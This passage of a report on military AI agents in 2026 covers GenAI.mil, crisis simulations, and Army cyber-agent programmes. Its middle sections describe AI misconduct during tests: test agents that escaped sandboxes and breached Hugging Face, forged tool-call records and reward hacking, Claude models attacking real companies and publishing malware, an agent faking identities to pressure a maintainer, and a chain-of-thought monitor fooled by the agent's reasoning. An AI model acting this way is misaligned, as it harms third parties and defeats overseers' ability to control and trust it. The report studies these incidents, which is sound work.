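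The user counts have a similar problem. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total for all users to date. Mazol's total was probably out of date, since it was the same as the one Stanley gave in June.

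By mid-April, Breaking Defense's source had counted 1.1 million sessions with the agents, or about 11 per agent, where a session is one person using one agent once. The weekly rate was about 180,000 sessions, fewer than two per agent. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) reports 1.2 million users that month, so the average user ran an agent about once every seven weeks. Since a popular agent could account for thousands of sessions a week, most of the others must have been idle.

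The popular agents drafted routine staff papers, such as reports on lessons learned and estimates of what an operation would require. A person is supposed to review each draft. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, told DefenseScoop that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress, which the team called its best in five years. The team was judging its own work, but even an adequate report would have been useful to it.

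In September a US official gave Vincent a very different account of the platform: "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents." (An API lets other software use a model.) The official also couldn't use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox, and claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. Yet in July Pentagon trainers had been teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents.

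The two accounts are mostly consistent, given what Agent Designer produces. In DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the military's Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, describes it as largely a tool for building customised chatbots. The user writes instructions, uploads reference documents and starts a chat. Schaeffer's agent could draw on public sources and uploaded files, and it wrote him a news brief every morning. It had no access to email or shared folders, so it could not send the brief to him or his team. The Pentagon counts such programs as agents, but the official apparently wanted one that could read an inbox and act on what it found, which the platform did not offer.

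Their accounts of the API are harder to reconcile. Schaeffer wrote that GenAI.mil had released one, though its connections often failed. Access may have differed between offices, or the official may not have counted an API that was so unreliable.

Some teams have built more capable tools with expert help. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his staff work alongside units and build on several platforms, including GenAI.mil and Maven. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, one of their agents cut the time needed for an incident report during the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick was describing his own team's work, but his account compares times for a specific task before and after the change, which the department-wide totals do not.

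The missing connections annoy users, but they also limit the harm an agent can do, such as sending a mistaken email. Breaking Defense contrasts the Pentagon's plans with Kiro, an Amazon agent that reportedly tried to improve a service by deleting it and starting again. Kiro had the access to do this without human approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

Pentagon officials point to GenAI.mil's security authorisation as a safeguard, but that authorisation concerns the handling of sensitive information, and an agent can handle information securely while getting the facts wrong. An intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Mazol plans to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks, where even a chatbot with no power to act can create security risks. Garrett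 Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical model that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into a list of the units least ready to fight. Nobody would have classified that list, because no single record contained it.

### China and other countries

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. In October 2025 a Reuters review of Chinese procurement records, patents and research papers found about a dozen People's Liberation Army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek. The arms maker NORINCO had shown a military vehicle that used a DeepSeek model and could reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

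A 3,600-fold gain in speed would matter only if the assessments were good. Tenders and papers show what the army wants, but Reuters could not establish how much of it had been built. Still, DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic could hardly arise over them.

The Guardian reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian communications so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. According to CSIS, some of America's NATO allies use the US military's Maven system.

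### Models in simulated crises

Military staffs do not publish their deliberations, so researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model play the leaders of eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored the actions by how much they escalated the conflict. They repeated the simulation with five models, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated, in patterns that were hard to predict. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks, most often with a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions safely.

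Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. Threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to withdraw or accommodate its opponent, even under acute pressure. New Scientist reported that they played 21 games and used at least one tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of them. Payne describes strategic nuclear attacks as rare.

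A simulation lets researchers run the same crisis many times and change only the model, so it can reveal tendencies that a single real case would not. A model that rarely considers backing down when it plays a leader may also omit that option when it advises one, and a commander using a tool like Agent Network would see only the options listed. Payne did not test this, but someone should before such a tool reaches a nuclear command.

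Neither experiment shows that a real staff using a language model would start a nuclear war. The models played heads of state, a role no government is known to have given them. They had no lawyers or allies to contradict them, and they may well have treated the simulated crisis as a game. The available actions and the wording of the scenario also affect the result, and 21 games are too few to show how much. Payne himself considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

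A better test would give the same intelligence to several human staffs, some with a model and some without, and include a few bad recommendations to see who catches them. The Army already runs regular experiments in which soldiers plan battles with COA-GPT, a research system whose agents they direct by drawing on a shared map, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Army researchers are studying how well soldiers can convey their intentions to the software. The same set-up could measure how often soldiers notice the software's mistakes.

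## April to September 2026: what cyber agents did in tests and whether they stayed in scope

Most of the Pentagon's agents write drafts or lists of options, which have no effect until a person acts on them, but a hacking agent works directly on computers, including other people's. By spring 2026, researchers had good tests of how well agents could attack a network, but little evidence about whether they would leave other networks alone. They got that evidence in the summer, when agents broke into real organisations during tests. None of these cases was a state operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were measuring what the models could do, and nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations.

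### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has agents attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. The attack in one range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a company's protected internal database. The agent has to map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer a program. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

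AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, which implies an average of about 18 in the seven that failed. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April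 version had got stuck in that range's ordinary IT systems, so the improvement is probably real.

In 2025, GTG-1002's operators had approved the main stages of each attack, whereas AISI's agents could go from the first scan to the stolen data on their own. But the ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because they had no active defenders or defensive software, the agent started with access to the network, and it was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The scores may still understate what the model can do, because its results were improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

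These scores don't measure whether an agent stays in scope. AISI told the model to take over the simulated network, so an agent that did so was following instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

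The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to write code that exploits it. The agent proves the code works by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It relied instead on sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model was responsible for most of the attack.

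The agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used this service as a message board. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. The three researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

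Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. But of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, more than 90% joined in.

OpenAI reports that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. They went from running code in one place to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies. They changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached the live service. OpenAI says its own customers'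 data was unaffected.

ExploitGym did not authorise any of this. The agents' *chains of thought*, the working text a model produces before it acts, show that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, reasoning that the results would be useful to the other agents.

### Why the agents did it

The two investigations differ on the agents' motives. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness, so they did not submit the flags. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how to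 fool the scorer.

The second explanation fits the order of events better, because the agents already had the answers when they attacked the company. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, was not in OpenAI's version of the test. Without that check, the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed to work longer.

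OpenAI blames the impossible tasks, the models' persistence and the influence of messages from other agents, and calls the combination rare and unexpected. But it also found that its training had encouraged some of this behaviour. Models had sometimes earned rewards for reaching a result by a route nobody intended, a problem known as *reward hacking*. In one training exercise, a model that was supposed to recreate a hidden program instead gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In a training run used to produce the main model in the attack, the model tried to probe off-limits parts of the environment more often as training went on.

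Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired the flaws the agents had used and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

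The agents' interest in changing their own records makes the case harder to investigate. In 2025, Claude had told GTG-1002's operators about passwords that did not work. Some of OpenAI's agents went further and faked the record of their tool calls, so that it showed one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the examples they saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. But successful fakes would be hard to find, so the investigators may have missed some.

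Their investigation had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had so much text that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment except about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. The main findings are still well supported, because the investigators had both the messages and the transcripts of the agents they were investigating.

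### Anthropic's test breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth in August.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for commercial models, but the models still had their safety training.

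| Model | What it did outside the exercise | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Took credentials, reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software | The package ran on 15 real systems; Claude used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
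| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6, in January | Broke into third parties' systems when it could not abort its task | No worse than the other three, on Anthropic's preliminary assessment |

The prompts did not say which systems were in scope or where Claude could look for the flag, so these cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the right name and Claude could reach it. A human tester would have asked before attacking it.

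Mythos 5 went much further to publish its package on PyPI. It needed an account, which required an email address, and it thought that getting one required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for the number, but eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

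Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. In July, it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that Claude had believed, arguably with good reason, that it was in a simulation. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

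The September conclusions rest partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models at points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often if it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the original incident, continued in most of the reruns. Anthropic had cited that model in July as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, so this result weakened the case for that optimism.

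Anthropic also built simulated tests based on the incidents. In one that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke this behaviour, so these figures are not rates for ordinary work. The July search gave a much lower figure, six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total covers every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Claude may have had no reason to try in many of them. The risk in a military or intelligence operation would depend on how often the agent got stuck and what else it could reach.

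Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to Anthropic's employees about confidential matters.

### Nineteen actions in AISI's tests

AISI's own agents also went out of scope between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on the two ranges a total of 122 times. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs.

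In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they trust, as NotPetya did through M.E.Doc. The agent proposed adding malicious code to an open-source project and researched its maintainers. It then created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

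The maintainer rejected the code. Someone else suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert. AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when a monitoring system reported data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but some of the out-of-scope activity had begun three days earlier.

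Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models stayed in scope in all 44 of their runs. The runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by a single agent.

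AISI's explanation resembles OpenAI's. The tasks were hard, the agents persisted, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. But agents with the correct instructions sometimes went beyond the task too, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such instructions. AISI does not yet know when the agents realised that they were dealing with real people.

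After the incident, AISI began auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It is also tightening network controls on its cyber ranges and adding monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. The monitoring addresses a gap, because in July the institute's general security system raised the alarm only after the agent had acted. AISI intends to have METR review the incident independently, but the two had not agreed on the scope of that review when AISI published its report.

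### What changes when the safeguards are on

All these tests ran without some of the protections that ordinary customers have, and the developers argue that those protections would have made a large difference. OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and agent framework it gives customers, and found that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers on one of its commercial models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies were assessing their own products, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary. But their claims are plausible, and a classifier that blocks hacking should also block hacking of the wrong target.

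A state that wants an agent for hacking cannot use such a classifier, because the classifier would also block authorised attacks. The Pentagon's version of Claude already allowed offensive cyber operations, and its monitoring software could not intervene. A group using an open-weight model can also leave out the developer's classifiers. In this respect, the tests are closer to state use than to ordinary commercial use.

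The comparison is less convincing for other safeguards. Much of OpenAI's improvement came from better instructions and a different framework. A military could use both, for example by listing the permitted addresses and telling the agent to stop if it ran out of options. Anthropic's exercises had no such list, and Opus 4.7's response to clues about authorisation suggests that one would help. It would also be clear from the start that a military agent's targets were real, which would remove the excuse Mythos 5 relied on. The main reason to doubt that these measures would work is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face identified the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway.

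Misconfiguration explains even less. It gave Claude internet access in Anthropic's tests, but AISI allowed access on purpose, and OpenAI's agents broke through controls meant to stop them. A state would have to connect its agent to somebody else's network for the operation to work at all. The agent would also be unable to break into some targets, and the agents in these tests were most likely to look elsewhere when they were stuck.

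One safeguard a state could keep is a second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI found that its reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. The equivalent for Claude Code would have blocked two of Anthropic's three main incidents. But another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought after the event, would have missed Mythos 5's attack through PyPI. Mythos 5 had written so persuasively about being in a simulation that the monitor accepted the claim.

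## June to October 2026: the US Army's own cyber agents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the US Army was already looking for cyber agents of its own. By October it had three efforts under way. Project Griffin would defend Army networks automatically. Task Force Lexington trains agents to do the jobs of people in a cyber unit. ECHOTRIBBLE, which became widely known through documents The Intercept obtained, is mainly for attacking an adversary's computers. Army Cyber Command, which runs the Army's operations on computer networks, is involved in all three.

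### Project Griffin

Griffin grew out of a war game held at the Pentagon on 27 April. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that officials asked 14 cybersecurity executives how to respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the Army drew up about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, including Griffin. The second would lure attackers away from the Army's most valuable systems to make them waste tokens elsewhere, and the third would automate tests of the Army's defences.

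Griffin's software, called IRON, would read the feeds from the Army's network sensors and respond to intruders faster than an analyst can. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) describes the requirements in detail. IRON would send commands to security products such as Microsoft Defender. The commands cover seven functions, and SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* gives firewall changes and patching as examples. Administrators must be able to set how confident the system has to be before it takes a given level of action, and they must have an "undo" function and a kill switch that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds. The software must also record everything it does.

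The Army has good reason to ask for all this. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber advisor, said its current monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure doesn't show how often the platform raises false alarms, which matter much more once software acts on them. If IRON mistook a supply office's nightly backup for data theft, it might cut the office off from the network, and the undo function would help only after somebody noticed. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried that an adversary could attack the agents themselves, so badly secured agents would leave the network worse off. He called the Hugging Face incident a "reality check".

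The Army received 108 submissions in about a week. On 16 October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the Project Griffin pilot, worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. In August Pugh had described agents that respond together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". Griffin is therefore at an early stage, and the Army has not yet settled how much the software may do on its own.

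### Task Force Lexington and the governance board

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April with about ten people under a colonel. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* describes its work as building agents, their supporting frameworks and the training for both simple staff processes and hunting for intruders. The task force trains each agent for a job that people at the command already do, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams normally consist of people who defend military networks. The agents practise in a sandbox, and the command has gradually let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network.

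At an Army conference on 12 October, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said of its agents, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop." Ceder reports in Military Times that people watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board inside the command decides which tasks an agent may continue without supervision. Human teams check the agents' work every day and retrain the agents if necessary. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* quotes Eubank as saying in August that the command had not let any agent "assume risk".

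Eubank also said that, so far, none of the agents had strayed. He described them as basic and "only allowed to do so much", so their record is limited evidence about agents with more freedom. That record also depends on the command noticing if an agent strays. A daily check might come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems within hours.

The command plans to loosen the guardrails step by step, possibly much sooner than it once expected. Under Eubank's predecessor, its plan had milestones leading to "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033", according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*. One attraction is speed. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. This is a single example from a commander who wants to expand the programme, and it doesn't show how good the work was.

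Unlike a recruit, an agent may be running on a different model a month after it earns trust. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, the joint command above the Army's, is building infrastructure that can switch between models from any vendor. The command's chief AI officer gave a Chinese open-weight model as an example of what operators might want. If the Army's agents work this way, the board will have to reassess an agent whenever its model is replaced.

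### What the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE

On 19 October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents that Army Cyber Command had circulated to potential contractors. The command is developing ECHOTRIBBLE, officially called the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool, with an Army technology centre and the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center. The Center is a non-profit in Augusta, Georgia, that connects the command with private companies.

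A public notice of 16 July asked companies for a tool that could navigate infrastructure by itself and identify and neutralise "threats or targets". The programme is mainly for offensive missions, according to a question-and-answer document for contractors summarised in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*, although the notice's description could also fit a defensive product. The document defines neutralising a target as disabling it permanently or temporarily, or deleting it from the system.

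Before an attack, operators could give the agent triggers that set what to attack and where. The agent would then search for the target undetected, on cloud networks, contested networks or air-gapped ones (those with no outside connection). The centre's project page says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It should report back as little as possible and hide any messages it has to send. In a scenario shown to vendors on 24 June, the agent starts on a laptop, finds other possible targets on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. Once finished, the agents should delete themselves, ideally before the victim notices them.

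These are requirements, and no working tool that meets them is publicly known to exist. The Army received 65 white papers and narrowed them to five, with an assessment event from 6 to 8 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, a second-hand French report, adds that the Army selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract, but other coverage doesn't confirm this.

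Some of the requirements may also be hard to combine. An agent on an air-gapped network cannot call a frontier model in a distant data centre, so its model has to run inside that network, and the largest models are far too big to run on an iPad. The Army might have to accept a less capable agent than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The model's developer also could not monitor its use on an air-gapped network.

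### Is this a human in the loop?

Taken literally, Eubank's statement and the ECHOTRIBBLE documents are consistent, because he was describing the agents his command uses now and ECHOTRIBBLE is something it hopes to buy. He also said openly that he expects to reduce the guardrails.

His method of control seems much harder to apply to ECHOTRIBBLE. The board can give an agent more freedom because people have seen what it did the day before. An agent that rarely reports back and then deletes itself leaves them little to examine. The same command will run Griffin, whose requirements describe a very different design.

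| | Project Griffin | ECHOTRIBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Where it would act | The Army's own network | Mainly adversaries' systems |
| Records | A complete audit trail | As few reports as possible, then self-deletion |
| Control during an operation | Adjustable thresholds and a kill switch | "Minimal human oversight" |
| Reversing a mistake | An undo function | Some damage could be permanent |

Secrecy explains part of the difference, since a detailed log on a victim's computer would help the victim. But people's main chance to use judgement would then come before the launch, when they choose the target, set the triggers and test the agent on a copy of the network. Officials could call this keeping a human in the loop, though it is much weaker control than Eubank described. Even GTG-1002's operators made perhaps four to six decisions during each attack. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's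 questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

### Three objections

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats. He said that AI systems have knowingly attacked the wrong targets and, in simulations, have been willing to kill to achieve their goals. His opposition is unsurprising, since he founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, but the summer's incidents support his claim about wrong targets. The simulations are weaker evidence, because researchers often design them to provoke bad behaviour.

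Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, worries more about the networks an agent passes through than about its final target. In his example, an adversary controls its operations from inside an American water utility, and the agent disables the utility on its way to the real target. Intelligence services pass through civilian networks, and an agent ordered to remove obstacles might treat the utility's computers as one. This could happen even if the agent identifies its final target perfectly.

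William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at the research organisation RAND, compared the agents with 19-year-old Marine corporals in Ramadi, Iraq. Armed forces trust corporals with live ammunition partly because the corporals know enough about the world to think, "Yeah, I probably shouldn't do that." Marcellino said that current public AI lacks this ability. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had recognised the attack as unethical, so better knowledge of the world would not have stopped them.

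Researchers at the Army's Cyber Institute share some of these concerns. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues argue that the technology is advancing faster than the means of using it responsibly, a gap they call a "control deficit". They say its causes include technical flaws, weak governance and a lack of trust between operators and agents.

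### When nobody can call home

The best military argument for an agent like ECHOTRIBBLE is that it could keep working when it can't reach its operators. If an enemy jams the connection, or the target has no outside connection, an agent that has to wait for approval will do nothing. Even where a message could get through, sending it might reveal the attack. Stuxnet's developers dealt with this by writing the whole attack in advance. With an agent, developers would need to know less about the target beforehand, because the agent could examine an unfamiliar machine and change its plan.

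Army officials also argue that they cannot hold back while others use the technology. Pugh said that fear should not stop the Army from "fully embracing" it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. Breaking Defense reports that Eubank's main lesson from the April exercise was that his command had to decide how much risk to accept from agents. An attack may move too quickly for people to approve each response. This is a stronger argument for Griffin than for ECHOTRIBBLE, because defenders cannot choose when an attack comes, while an attacker usually has time to plan.

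Lost communications justify autonomy only where an agent can't contact its operators. ECHOTRIBBLE is also supposed to work in the cloud, where a person could often approve the final step if the Army accepted some risk of discovery. On an isolated network, nobody can recall an agent that has gone wrong, so its developers need to build in much better limits beforehand.

### Which limits the design keeps

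Only one of the three grounds for expecting bounded harm, the test for the right target, clearly applies to ECHOTRIBBLE, and it applies only in part. The triggers could be a strict test if ordinary code checked them before the agent damaged anything, as in Stuxnet. They would be much weaker if they were instructions interpreted by a language model, because the model can mistake one target for another, as Claude did in Anthropic's tests. Even a strict trigger might leave the copying uncontrolled, as Stuxnet's test did, because ECHOTRIBBLE would have to copy itself to some devices before it could detect what was on the rest of the network.

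The Army has named a few results it wants, such as a disabled machine, but the agent would choose the steps itself and would no longer be limited to a fixed list of actions. It would reportedly have to delete itself once its work is done, but that requirement wouldn't cover an agent that can't find its target. In the summer's tests, agents were most likely to go out of scope when they were stuck. Self-deletion could still limit the damage if it also applied after a set time or a failed search.

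The last ground, a lack of skills outside one domain, may or may not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE, depending on which model the contractor uses. A small model trained only to work on computer networks might be unable to do much else. A general-purpose model would keep its other abilities, including the ones Mythos 5 used to invent people and pressure a software maintainer in AISI's tests.

Griffin keeps far more of the old limits, even if its contractors use a frontier model. The model could choose only from commands that the Army's security products already accept, and people could reverse those commands. It could still disconnect a great many computers by mistake, but they would be the Army's own, and administrators would have a record of which ones to reconnect.

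## August to December 2026: open agent frameworks in state-linked intrusions

ECHOTRIBBLE was still a set of requirements in October 2026, but by then anyone could download a cruder hacking agent for free. That removed much of the work behind an operation like GTG-1002's. In 2025 the group had to write its own framework, and ran it on Claude, where Anthropic could monitor them and close their accounts. A year later, state-linked groups were using frameworks published by others that worked with several companies' models.

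### Four days in Taiwan

On 12 August the Financial Times reported findings by Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, that suspected Chinese hackers had used AI agents to break into government systems in Taiwan at the start of July. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports that Dream found an archive of 1,395 files online while tracking hackers. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes the archive as the attackers' entire workspace. This let Dream study the operation from the attackers' side, while investigators often have only the traces left on a victim's computers.

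The attackers had built their system from Hermes and OpenClaw, two free frameworks that let a language model carry out long tasks. It ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents started from a single government portal and attacked in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July. They mapped 21 connected systems, broke into 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. When one route failed, they tried another, and they used the results of earlier attacks to improve later ones.

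The operation then spread to Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies and some of the government's IT suppliers. It is unclear whether a person chose these targets or the agents found and pursued them on their own. If the agents did, only the operators know whether the targets were within the agents' mandate.

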